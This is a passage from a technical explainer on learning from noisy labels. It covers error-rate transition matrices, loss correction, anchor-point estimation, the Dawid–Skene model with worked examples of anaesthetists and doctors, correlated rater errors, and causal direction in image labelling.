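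The data can sometimes show that the assumed error rates are wrong. If the checkers pass only 6% of the claims on another website, the formula with δ = 0.1 gives an impossible share of accurate claims, −5.7%. Checkers who pass a tenth of inaccurate claims should pass at least a tenth of any collection, so unless the 6% is a sampling accident, either the rates are wrong or the errors depend on something besides the target. This test can miss wrong rates. The overall pass rate of 38% is compatible with both careful and careless checkers, and only the 24% pass rate for health claims ruled out the careless ones.

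If errors depend on the input, each input needs its own matrix. Suppose ε is 0.4 for health claims and 0.1 for sports claims, while δ is 0.1 for both. Pass rates of 24% and 52% then imply that 28% of health claims and 52.5% of sports claims are accurate. Using a single matrix with ε = 0.2 would instead give 20% and 60%. If there are equally many claims on each subject, both calculations put the overall share at about 40%, so checking that share would not reveal the mistake. A specialist could measure the error rates for two subjects separately, but when every input is different, as with photographs, further assumptions are needed.

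### Training with a known matrix

Loss correction builds the matrix into training. A developer could instead train a network on the raw marks and apply the formula to its outputs, but the formula would turn any output below δ into a negative probability.

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Let ℓ₁ be the loss that a prediction would incur if the claim were accurate, and ℓ₀ the loss if it were not. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the corrected losses are

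- (0.9ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀)/0.7 for a claim marked "accurate", and
- (0.8ℓ₀ − 0.1ℓ₁)/0.7 for a claim marked "inaccurate".

An accurate claim incurs the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. In the average, the ℓ₀ terms cancel, leaving exactly ℓ₁, the loss from training on the truth. A drawback of the negative terms is that the corrected loss can fall below zero. The bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove on the error from a finite sample contains the same factor 1/(1 − ε − δ) as before.

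Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to any number of classes by multiplying the vector of losses by T⁻¹. They call this backward correction and compare it with forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. The network outputs its estimate of P(Y* | X), and a fixed final step converts this into label probabilities. An output of 0.9 becomes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and training compares this with the mark. After training, the developer removes the final step. If T has an inverse and the network is flexible enough, the best-fitting network is the one that training on true answers would produce. Forward correction doesn't compute the inverse, which may be why it usually worked better in their experiments.

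For tasks that only require the more likely class, Natarajan and colleagues also propose a simpler method, which weights mistakes according to the label the checkers gave. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a kind of claim is more likely accurate than not when checkers pass more than 45% of such claims. Giving mistakes a weight of 0.55 on claims marked "accurate" and 0.45 on the others moves the classifier's threshold to 45%.

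Patrini and colleagues tested loss correction by deliberately mislabelling images. In the hardest version, they gave 60% of the images in certain classes the label of a similar class, for example labelling a 2 as a 7, so the wrong label was more common than the right one. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Images | No correction | Forward correction, true matrix | Forward correction, estimated matrix |
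|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10, 32-layer network) | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

Forward correction removed most of the damage when it used the true matrix. The benefit was smaller when it used a matrix estimated from the noisy labels, and there was no benefit for the 100 classes.

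Real errors were harder to correct. On a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from images that also had clean labels. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, possibly because one matrix can't represent errors that vary from photograph to photograph. Training on 50,000 clean images alone gave 75.2%. Training with forward correction first and then continuing on the clean images gave the best result, 80.4%.

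### Where the error rates come from

Knowing the true frequency of each class is generally not enough to locate the boundary between the classes if the error rates are unknown. Suppose 40% of claims are accurate and checkers pass 38%. Error rates of ε = 0.05 and δ = 0 fit these figures, as do ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, but the first pair puts the boundary at a pass rate of 47.5% and the second at 45%. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* allows an exception when the two classes are equally common, because the boundary is then the overall pass rate, whatever the error rates are.

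The most direct way to estimate the error rates is from a validation sample, such as the specialist's 500 randomly chosen claims. Suppose 200 of them are accurate and 300 inaccurate. If the checkers rejected 40 of the accurate claims and passed 30 of the inaccurate ones, the estimates are ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. These estimates have sampling error. Even if the checkers marked an unlimited number of other claims, the corrected share would be uncertain by about 4 percentage points, no better than using the specialist's 500 answers alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its confidence interval and narrows the interval by choosing how many validation items to take from each class.

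The same 500 claims support a more precise calculation. Of the 190 that the checkers passed, 160 were accurate (84%), and of the 310 they rejected, 40 were accurate (13%). Applying these percentages to the full set of marks again gives 40%, but with a margin of about 3 points. The percentages hold only for the present mixture of claims. If 70% of next month's claims are accurate, 95% of passed claims will be accurate, even if the checkers work exactly as before. This is why Pearl prefers the error rates, P(S | Y*), to P(Y* | S). He considers them more reliable and more likely to carry over to new settings.

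Applying error rates measured on one set of items to another still requires an assumption that the rates are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs taken from different reviewers' reports were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives ε ≈ 0.13 and δ ≈ 0.03. The paper used the same rates in its correction for pairs in which both reviewers were human, although the calibration set contained no such pairs, and calls this assumption "plausible but untested".

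The error rates can also come from anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. If x is an anchor point for class i, then P(Y* = i | X = x) = 1, and the label probabilities at x are row i of the transition matrix. For instance, if checkers pass 80% of claims like "Paris is the capital of France", then ε is 0.2.

Some methods look for anchor points without being told where they are. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates an error rate as the lowest probability of a label over all inputs. Patrini and colleagues take the input with the highest predicted probability for each label and read off the whole row. This requires

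- at least one anchor point for every class,
- a network that estimates P(S | X) accurately, and
- the same transition matrix at every input.

Without anchor points, the method can fail badly. Suppose the network cannot distinguish one health claim from another, or one sports claim from another, and the pass rates are 24% for health and 52% for sports. Treating these extremes as anchor points gives δ = 0.24 and ε = 0.48. These values imply that no health claims and all sports claims are accurate, when the true shares for careful checkers are 20% and 60%.

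The second requirement is also hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident, giving probabilities more extreme than the true matrix allows. A network that outputs 2% where the true pass rate is 10% will make δ look like 0.02. Their method avoids this step by fitting the matrix and the rule together and favouring rules whose predictions differ as much as possible between inputs. It still assumes that anchor points exist. If error rates vary between inputs, a search for extreme probabilities will tend to pick the inputs that people label most consistently, and so underestimate errors elsewhere.

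*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) weakens the first requirement. At every input, the label probabilities are a mixture of the rows of T, so they lie inside a shape with those rows as its corners. Many such shapes contain all the label probabilities, and the method chooses the smallest. This recovers T if the true class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered", meaning roughly that they reach far enough towards every corner. With three or more classes, this condition is weaker than requiring anchor points, but with two classes the paper's definition is equivalent to requiring them.

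### Other proxies

Further measurements of the same hidden variable can also reveal the error rates. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, give conditions under which proxies of a confounder restore a causal effect without an external study. For the hospital, the second proxy could be a blood test Z. The test and the note must be independent once severity is known, the note must not influence recovery, and certain matrices of observed probabilities must be invertible. Under these conditions, the data determine the nurses' error rates, and Pearl's inversion uses those rates to recover the causal effect.

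In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) found that two proxies can identify the effect even when they don't identify the error rates. Suppose nurses noted 45% of all patients in a hospital as severe. Among patients who took the drug, they noted 76% of those with a positive test and 33% of those with a negative test as severe. A mixture of these patients with 27% positives and 73% negatives would also have 45% noted as severe. Because the nurses err at the same rates in every group, the mixture must also have the hospital's share of severe patients. If 43% of the positives and 73% of the negatives recovered, the mixture's recovery rate is 65%, which is the rate we would see if everyone took the drug.

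The calculation requires that the test is unrelated to recovery among patients with the same severity and treatment, and that the note is unrelated to the test and the treatment among patients with the same severity. The note's frequencies must also differ between test results, which can be confirmed from the data. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second proxy with data from several settings, such as different hospitals, provided the mix of severity varies enough between them.

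We still don't know from this how many patients were severe. The method of Miao and colleagues is therefore of little use for labelling, where the hidden variable is the target. Recovering it generally requires three measurements that are independent given the target, such as separate readings by three doctors.

### Audits with known sampling probabilities

An audit can also use known sampling probabilities instead of error rates, as in the July 2026 paper *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. In its three-tier design, every item gets an automated score, a random sample of items also gets labels from human coders, and an adjudicator decides the labels for a random part of that sample. The researchers set the probability of selection at each stage.

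Suppose the task is to find personal attacks in online comments. From the score and the coders' labels, a model predicts a 30% chance that the adjudicator would call a certain comment an attack. The comment has a one-in-four chance of being adjudicated. If it isn't, its value stays at 0.3. If it is, and the adjudicator calls it an attack (coded as 1), the method multiplies the prediction error of 0.7 by four and adds the result to 0.3, giving 3.1. If the adjudicator would call the comment an attack, its average value over the random selection is 0.25 × 3.1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 1, which matches the verdict. A worse prediction would give the same average, but the value would vary more.

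A second correction of the same form extends the result from the coded sample to all items. A value like 3.1 has no meaning for a single comment, but averages and regression coefficients computed from such values are correct in large samples. The method needs no assumptions about the coders' errors because it does not invert an error matrix.

In simulations with a true regression coefficient of 1, estimates that treated the automated scores or the coders' labels as correct were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Taking the coders' majority label didn't help, because both coders tended to err on the same hard items. With the corrections, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Using the coders' labels as well as the adjudicator's verdicts reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% in two scenarios, but by only about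 1% in the third, where the scores and coders were inaccurate and there were few verdicts.

Researchers can reduce the number of expert labels they need by choosing carefully which items experts label. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, estimate how street outreach to homeless people affects housing, partly from caseworkers' notes. Their method more often selects records with uncertain outcomes and clients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got. It needed 43% to 91% fewer expert labels than random selection to produce equally narrow confidence intervals. Because the researchers select records using only recorded information, they know that selection is unrelated to the missing outcomes among records with the same recorded information.

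These designs still depend on how the truth is defined. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* defines it as the verdict of the chosen adjudication protocol. A test on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments had no such verdicts, so a separate panel of crowdworkers supplied the reference answers. The corrected estimates came within 0.01 of the panel's coefficient, while the uncorrected ones were off by 0.33 to 0.39. This result shows agreement with the panel's idea of a personal attack. If an adjudication protocol overlooks sarcastic attacks, the corrected estimates will miss them too, however many comments the adjudicator reads.

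## Several doctors grading the same patients

An audit needs an adjudicator whose verdicts count as correct. In medicine there may be only several doctors who have judged the same patients and sometimes disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for estimating each doctor's error rates from those judgements alone. The method works if the doctors' errors are unrelated, but if the errors have a common source, it can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong answers.

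### The anaesthetists' grades

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the data from the 1979 paper. Five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4, using a standard form for each patient. The first anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades.

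Dawid and Skene's model has a single unobserved cause behind all the grades:

Y* → S₁,  Y* → S₂,  …,  Y* → S₅.

Here Y* is the patient's true class and S_j is the grade from anaesthetist j. Each anaesthetist also has a separate labeller variable H_j, which affects only that person's grades. Once we know a patient's true class, one anaesthetist's grade therefore tells us nothing about another's. This is the conditional independence of labels. Averaging over H_j gives anaesthetist j a transition matrix, and the probability of a set of grades is

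P(s₁, …, s₅) = Σ_y P(Y* = y) · P(s₁ | y) · … · P(s₅ | y).

The model treats the first anaesthetist's three grades as independent in the same way. This is doubtful, because a doctor who misreads an unusual form may well make the same mistake a few weeks later.

If we knew the true classes, we could count each anaesthetist's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the likely classes. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm starts from a guess, such as the share of votes for each grade, and alternates between the two:

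1. From the current error rates and class frequencies, compute the probability of each class for each patient, using Bayes' rule.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts, and use them to re-estimate the error rates and class frequencies.

Suppose the first step gives a patient a 38% chance of being in class 1 and a 62% chance of being in class 2. If an anaesthetist graded this patient 1, the second step counts that grade as 0.38 of a correct grade on class 1 and 0.62 of an error on class 2. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is sure to reach only a local optimum, so a bad starting guess can lead to a bad answer, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*.

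Pullin and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of the model. These are their estimates for the first anaesthetist.

| True class | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Graded 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 85% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 79% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 9% | 13% | 69% |

The anaesthetists grade differently. One of the first anaesthetist's colleagues gave a 3 to an estimated 31% of class 2 patients. The model gives one class a probability close to 1 for 40 of the 45 patients. Its least certain classification is of a patient with the 38% and 62% chances used above.

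The 69% in the last row of the table is based on very little data. The theory of identification assumes unlimited patients, but the model assigns only one to class 4. The estimate therefore combines three grades of that patient's form with a prior assumption equivalent to eight imaginary grades, 60% of them correct. When Pullin and colleagues fitted the same model by finding the most probable values instead of averaging over the plausible ones, they got 97%.

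### Why three raters are needed

Counting the unknowns and the observed frequencies helps explain why error rates can be recovered without knowing any correct answers. With two classes, the unknowns are the frequency of one class and two error rates, ε and δ, for each rater. The data are the frequencies of all combinations of labels, which add up to 1, so the others determine any one of them.

| Raters | Free probabilities in the data | Unknowns |
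|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Two raters are too few, however many patients they see. Three raters give as many equations as unknowns.

Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, because some equations may repeat information in the others. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, by Allman, Matias and Rhodes, cites a case with three classes and four yes/no raters. There are 14 unknowns and 15 equations, one for each free probability, but the model can produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions, so infinitely many combinations of error rates and class frequencies fit the same data.

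The mathematician Joseph Kruskal found a sufficient condition in the 1970s. It uses what is now called the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. Suppose three raters label items from r classes, all of which occur, and their labels are independent given the class. If the Kruskal ranks of their transition matrices satisfy

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

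then the data identify the class frequencies and all three matrices, except for the names of the classes.

For two classes, the three raters' Kruskal ranks must sum to at least 6. A rater's matrix has rank 2 unless ε + δ = 1, when its two rows are identical and the rank is 1. Three raters who all respond to the target therefore reach exactly 6. If one of them guesses, the sum falls to 5, and there are effectively only two raters. For the anaesthetists' four classes, the sum must be at least 10. Three raters whose matrices each have four independent rows reach 12, so one of them could use a cruder scale. A rater who only marks patients "fit" or "unfit" contributes 2, which brings the sum to 10, provided no two classes have the same chance of being marked fit.

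Allman and colleagues extend the condition to more raters by sorting them into three groups and treating each group's combined labels as one label. For example, five yes/no raters are enough for four classes. Two pairs of raters each have four possible combinations of labels, and the fifth rater has two possible labels, so the ranks can again add up to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Their result is generic, meaning it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. The exceptions include cases where every rater treats two classes alike. Close to an exception, the parameters are identifiable, but estimating them may take very many labels.

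The ratings alone never determine which class is which. If we swap the names "healthy" and "ill" for the true classes throughout the model, it fits the data equally well, but raters who were usually right are now usually wrong. With four classes, there are 24 ways to assign the names. Choosing one requires an outside assumption, typically that the raters are better than chance.

### A worked example with three raters

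Suppose each label is +1 or −1, and three doctors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever class is true. For a doctor with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1, the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. The doctors' values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

The product of two doctors' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their errors are independent, its average is the product of their values of a:

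- first and second doctors: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- first and third doctors: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- second and third doctors: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Anyone can compute these averages from the labels. To recover the first doctor's accuracy, multiply the two averages that involve this doctor and divide by the third:

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a₁ is 0.8, which means the first doctor is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. This is the exchange of names again, and we can rule it out if we know that at least one doctor is better than chance.

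Knowing the doctors' accuracies doesn't determine each patient's class. Suppose the classes are equally common, and the first doctor says +1 while the other two say −1. The probability that the first doctor is right and the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. Given these labels, the first doctor therefore has about a 49% chance of being right. The best possible rule for combining the three labels is right for 90.2% of patients, compared with 90% for the first doctor alone. Under the Dawid–Skene model with known error rates, the error of the best rule falls exponentially as raters are added, according to the 2024 review by Ibrahim and colleagues.

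The example needs only pairs of doctors because each doctor has a single unknown accuracy. With full transition matrices, we normally need to know how often each combination of three doctors' labels occurs, which takes more data to estimate. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that pairs suffice if every class has a near-expert, a rater who hardly ever gives that label to anything else. If one radiologist writes "tumour" only when there is a tumour, we can use the scans they marked to estimate how often a second radiologist misses tumours. We don't need to know in advance who the near-experts are.

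Estimating workers' error rates usually gives more accurate labels than counting votes. The 2024 review compares methods on three datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Majority voting gave the wrong answer for 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of the items. Dawid and Skene's algorithm reduced this to 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3%. The review concludes that methods with a proof of identifiability consistently work well, but such a proof applies only if the data satisfy its assumptions. In the review's own results, one method with a proof, which assumes that each worker has a single accuracy, was wrong on 43.0%, 27.8% and 49.1% of the items.

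### Errors that depend on the input

So far, each rater has had one transition matrix for all patients. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, let every input have its own matrix T(x). They assume that the labels for an input are independent given the target and all follow T(x). They call a label informative if T(x) has full rank. Under these assumptions, three informative labels per input are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x), again apart from the names of the classes.

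One label per patient is too few, as in the fact-checkers' 38% example. For two classes, comparing the number of free probabilities with the number of unknowns shows why three labels are needed. Because all the labels follow the same matrix, only the number of positive labels matters. Two labels can include zero, one or two positives, and the probabilities of these outcomes sum to one, so only two are free. But there are three unknowns: ε, δ and the chance that the answer is positive. Three labels give three free probabilities, which matches the number of unknowns.

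The theorem assumes that we know the distribution of the three labels at x, but three labels on one item are a single draw from it. Liu and colleagues discuss taking the second and third labels from an item's two nearest neighbours, which works if all three items have the same true class and the same matrix. In earlier work they cite, more than 99% of items shared a class with their neighbours when a network trained on correct labels measured the similarity. With a network trained on noisy labels, the share was mostly around 80% or higher.

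The requirement that labels be informative fails when labellers see only the input, as the anaesthetists did with the form. Their labels cannot depend on the truth at a fixed input, so all the rows of T(x) are equal and no number of labels is enough to recover the truth.

The form can also break conditional independence. If it omits a heart condition, all five anaesthetists may grade the patient too favourably, making the same error even though they never spoke to one another.

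### A shared misconception

Return to the three doctors, and suppose that they all learned the same mistaken rule, which reverses their view of a random 20% of patients. Write B for the shared belief, the class that the rule implies. It equals Y* for 80% of patients and −Y* for the rest. The doctors' labels match B 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and these deviations from B are independent. The labeller variable H now includes a part that all three doctors share, and the graph is

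Y* → B ← H,  B → S₁,  B → S₂,  B → S₃.

The pairwise products still average 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, because reversing two labels at once does not change their product. The whole distribution of labels is exactly the same as it would be if B were the truth and nobody had a misconception, so the calculation again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

| Doctor | Apparent accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
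| First | 90% | 74% |
| Second | 80% | 68% |
| Third | 70% | 62% |

The first doctor is right 74% of the time, either by following the belief when it is correct (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or by departing from it when it is wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The method also gets the class frequencies wrong. If 10% of patients are ill, the belief classifies 26% of patients as ill, and the method will estimate 26%.

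Adding more doctors with the same training doesn't help recover the true target. Labels from a thousand of them would reveal B for nearly every patient, but B would still be wrong for one patient in five. Agreement between raters identifies a common cause of their labels, but concluding that this cause is the target requires a separate assumption.

The assumption is easy to test with a few reliable answers. If a specialist determines the correct grades for 100 randomly chosen patients, the first doctor will have graded roughly 74 of them correctly, give or take 9, which is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy.

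### When only some raters share a cause

The damage can be worse when one rater does not share the misconception. Suppose two doctors had the same teacher. Each follows the teacher's belief 90% of the time, and the belief is right for 80% of patients, so each doctor is right 74% of the time. A third doctor, who trained elsewhere, is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The pairwise averages are 0.64 for the two pupils and 0.288 for each pupil with the outsider. The three-rater formula then estimates accuracies of 90% for the pupils and 68% for the outsider, which ranks the most accurate doctor last.

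The model fits these labels perfectly, because once we know the teacher's belief, we learn nothing more about the pupils' labels from the outsider's label. The same would be true with four or forty pupils and one outsider.

Pullin and colleagues' second example could be a case of this kind, but nobody can tell from the labels. Five dentists looked for decay in X-rays of several thousand teeth. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, and only the fifth dentist saw decay in another 789. Under the model, the fifth dentist finds 91% of decayed teeth but also wrongly flags 31% of healthy ones. The others find between 41% and 71% of decayed teeth and wrongly flag at most 10% of healthy ones. At these rates, the fifth dentist is about eight times as likely to be the only one to flag a tooth if it is healthy as if it is decayed. But if the other four had all learned to overlook early decay, many of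 the 789 teeth would be decayed and the fifth dentist would be the most perceptive. Examining the teeth themselves could show which explanation is right.

With a second outsider, a shared cause can be detected. Suppose a fourth doctor is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's. The average product for the two outsiders is 0.36. If a single common cause explained all four doctors' labels, multiplying the averages for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 would give the same number as multiplying those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4. Here the results are 0.23 and 0.08, so one common cause cannot explain the labels.

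We still can't tell from this test which pair to trust, because the same averages would result if the outsiders shared the misconception and the two pupils had been taught correctly. With a third group, we can treat each group's belief as a rater and recover how reliable it is, provided the groups' misconceptions are independent. If all the groups were wrong in the same way, we again couldn't recover the truth.

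The 2024 review describes a method based on this kind of graph, in which the target influences each group's hidden belief, and that belief influences the labels of the group's members. The method sorts raters into groups by how strongly their labels correlate, estimates each group's belief with a Dawid–Skene model, and then combines the beliefs. On simulated data with 80 raters in four groups, it was more accurate than methods that ignore the groups. Because the simulation was built with such groups in it, this result provides little evidence of how well the method would find them among real raters.

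Other models add a difficulty parameter for each item, which allows raters to make more errors on the same hard items. But a shared misconception also pushes everyone towards the same wrong answer. If all the raters agree on that answer, the item looks easy, and a difficulty estimate based on their labels will not reveal the mistake.

Language models used as judges raise the same problem. Models are often trained on much the same text, and sometimes on one another's outputs, so a panel of five may make the same mistakes. Their agreement could then provide little more evidence than one model's judgment.

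A text can also mislead several human coders in the same way. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) discusses a study of speeches about immigration in the US Congress. At least two coders judged the tone of each of 3,643 passages as favourable, neutral or hostile to immigrants. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers inferred a "true" label for each passage from the coders' labels, and a classifier trained on the inferred labels matched those labels about 65% of the time. That figure measures how well the classifier reproduces the coders' common view, so if irony misled most of the coders about a passage, a correct label from the classifier would count as an error.

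Nakamura uses several annotations per text to correct errors in estimates such as the difference in tone between parties. The correction assumes that coders' errors depend on neither the true label nor the content of the text, which would be false if coders tended to misread irony. Unlike many methods for combining labels, his includes a test of this assumption, for which the researchers label a small number of texts themselves. As with the specialist and the 100 patients, the test works because these labels do not come from the coders.

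### Whether there is one truth

All of these methods assume that a true target exists and that changing it would change the labels, which is what an arrow from Y* to a label means. This is easy to accept for tooth decay, but it is less clear that each patient has a true grade on a four-point scale of health. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate the true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Fitting the model cannot show whether such a grade exists, because the analyst chooses the number of classes in advance, and a model with four classes will sort patients into four classes even if their health varies continuously.

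For some tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the single truth with one for each annotator. In their example, two people judge whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes on both occasions and the other says no on both. Neither has made a slip, because they have different standards. In the graph, the shared meaning of the item influences each person's own truth, which then influences that person's label:

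Y* → Y*_j → S_j.

If each annotator labels each item only once, the labels cannot separate differences in standard from slips. Suppose an annotator's standard differs from the shared one on 10% of items, and the annotator also slips 10% of the time. With two classes, the annotator's labels differ from the shared answer 18% of the time. An annotator who accepts the shared standard but slips 18% of the time has the same transition matrix.

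Asking people twice helps to separate slips from stable differences, but a stable difference may still be an error. The person who wrongly rejected the claim about vitamin D and bone fractures also gave the same answer both times. The labels for "You're being ridiculous" have the same pattern, but we call the vitamin D case a mistake and the other a difference in standards because we believe there is a fact about vitamin D. In preference data, too, a stable difference may be a difference in taste or an error.

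Chew and colleagues looked for signs of individual truths in VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of statements. Four annotators labelled whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

The results depended on the definition of an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, error rates varied more between items than between annotators, and the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. The second finding is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. The definition also counts a mistake as correct whenever most annotators share it.

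When an error was defined as a label that the annotator later rejected, errors varied almost entirely between annotators rather than between items. Under this definition, the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Annotators apparently found their own readings of these items coherent even when others disagreed.

A third analysis examined which annotators accepted whose labels. Overall, they accepted about 90% of the labels. The table shows how much of the variation in acceptance the model attributes to each source.

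| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| Particular pairings of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the dataset fits individual truths better than a single shared one. They cite the variance for pairings, which suggests that some annotators consistently understand each other better than others do. But by their own criterion, individual truths should make the variances for labellers and pairings much larger than the variance for items, and both are much smaller here. The largest component, strictness, could simply mean that some judges set a higher bar for accepting an explanation. The pairings also include people judging their own labels, so part of the variance for pairings may come from annotators approving their own work. The dataset also had only four annotators,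 too few to estimate differences between people reliably.

Even a strong pattern of pairings would have more than one explanation. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two annotators may agree because they follow the same shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both statements, or because they learned from the same guidelines. Annotators may also split into experts and novices, with the two groups disagreeing because they differ in knowledge. The written explanations could help distinguish these cases, since people may give the same label for different reasons.

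## Labelled photographs and medical scans

When each item has only one label, the inputs may supply some of the missing information. Photographs of the same digit tend to look alike, so a large unlabelled collection may fall into groups that match the true classes. Whether to expect such groups depends on the direction of the arrow between the input X and the target Y*, which the labelling graph left open.

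### Does the truth cause the input?

Yao and colleagues describe how a picture enters Street View House Numbers, a dataset of digits photographed from the street. Someone makes a plate with the house number and fixes it near the door. A camera on a passing car photographs the plate in whatever light there is, and an annotator later looks at the photograph and records a digit. The number on the house is therefore a cause of the photograph (Y* → X).

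In other cases, a thought experiment from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) can help settle whether the image is a cause of the annotation. It is if editing the image before anyone records the annotation could change the annotation. For example, retouching an 8 in a photograph of a house number to look like a 3 would change what the annotator writes, but not the house's actual number.

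Two of their medical examples have opposite causal directions. In the first, a laboratory examines tissue from a skin lesion for melanoma, and the biopsy result stands in for the disease. Editing a photograph of the lesion would not change that result, so the disease causes the photograph. Predicting the disease from the photograph is therefore anticausal, meaning it goes from effect to cause. In the second, radiologists outline a brain tumour on an MRI scan. Changing the pixels could change the outline, so the scan causes the outline, and predicting the outline is causal. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" also depends on how the lesion looks, so the same photograph can be used in either kind of task.

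Castro and colleagues use one letter for whatever annotation a model learns to predict. Here the radiologist's outline is a label, S, separate from the target, Y*. If the developer wants to predict the actual edge of the tumour, the graph is Y* → X → S, as with the house number. If the developer wants to predict the outline that a careful expert would draw on this scan, the arrow between the scan and the target is X → Y*. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on the outlines learns how radiologists draw them rather than the true anatomy.

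Radiology reports are harder to classify because a report that appears to be based only on the scan may also reflect blood tests the radiologist saw. The extra information complicates the graph but can help recover the true target, because the report can then depend on the disease even among patients with identical scans.

### What unlabelled images reveal

The direction matters because of the principle of independent mechanisms, which assumes that the processes generating a system's variables do not inform or influence one another. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) formulates the principle this way and illustrates it with the altitude and average temperature of cities. We can't learn how air cools with height from where the Swiss and the Austrians built their cities, and the same physics applies in both countries. But the probability of each altitude given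 the temperature depends on both the physics and the choice of sites, so it may differ between the countries.

With two variables, the principle implies that P(cause) contains no information about P(effect | cause). Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, apply this to semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from some labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs improve only the estimate of P(X). If X causes Y*, the rule P(Y* | X) is the mechanism, and P(X) contains no information about it. If Y* causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y*), and

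P(X = x) = Σ_y P(Y* = y) · P(X = x | Y* = y),

P(Y* = y | X = x) = P(Y* = y) · P(X = x | Y* = y) / P(X = x).

When the target causes the input, the distribution of inputs and the rule for predicting the target from an input both depend on how often each target value occurs and how the target produces the input. The distribution can therefore contain information about the rule. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that unlabelled inputs can help in this case, but not when the input causes the target.

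Suppose a computer scores the irregularity of skin lesions from 0 to 10, and benign lesions score around 2 and melanomas around 7. The scores of unlabelled photographs will form two humps, and the gap between them suggests where to put the boundary. Now suppose we want to predict which lesions a clinic will refer, and the clinic refers every lesion that scores above 3. We cannot infer this threshold from the distribution of scores, because the clinic could have chosen 6 for the same patients.

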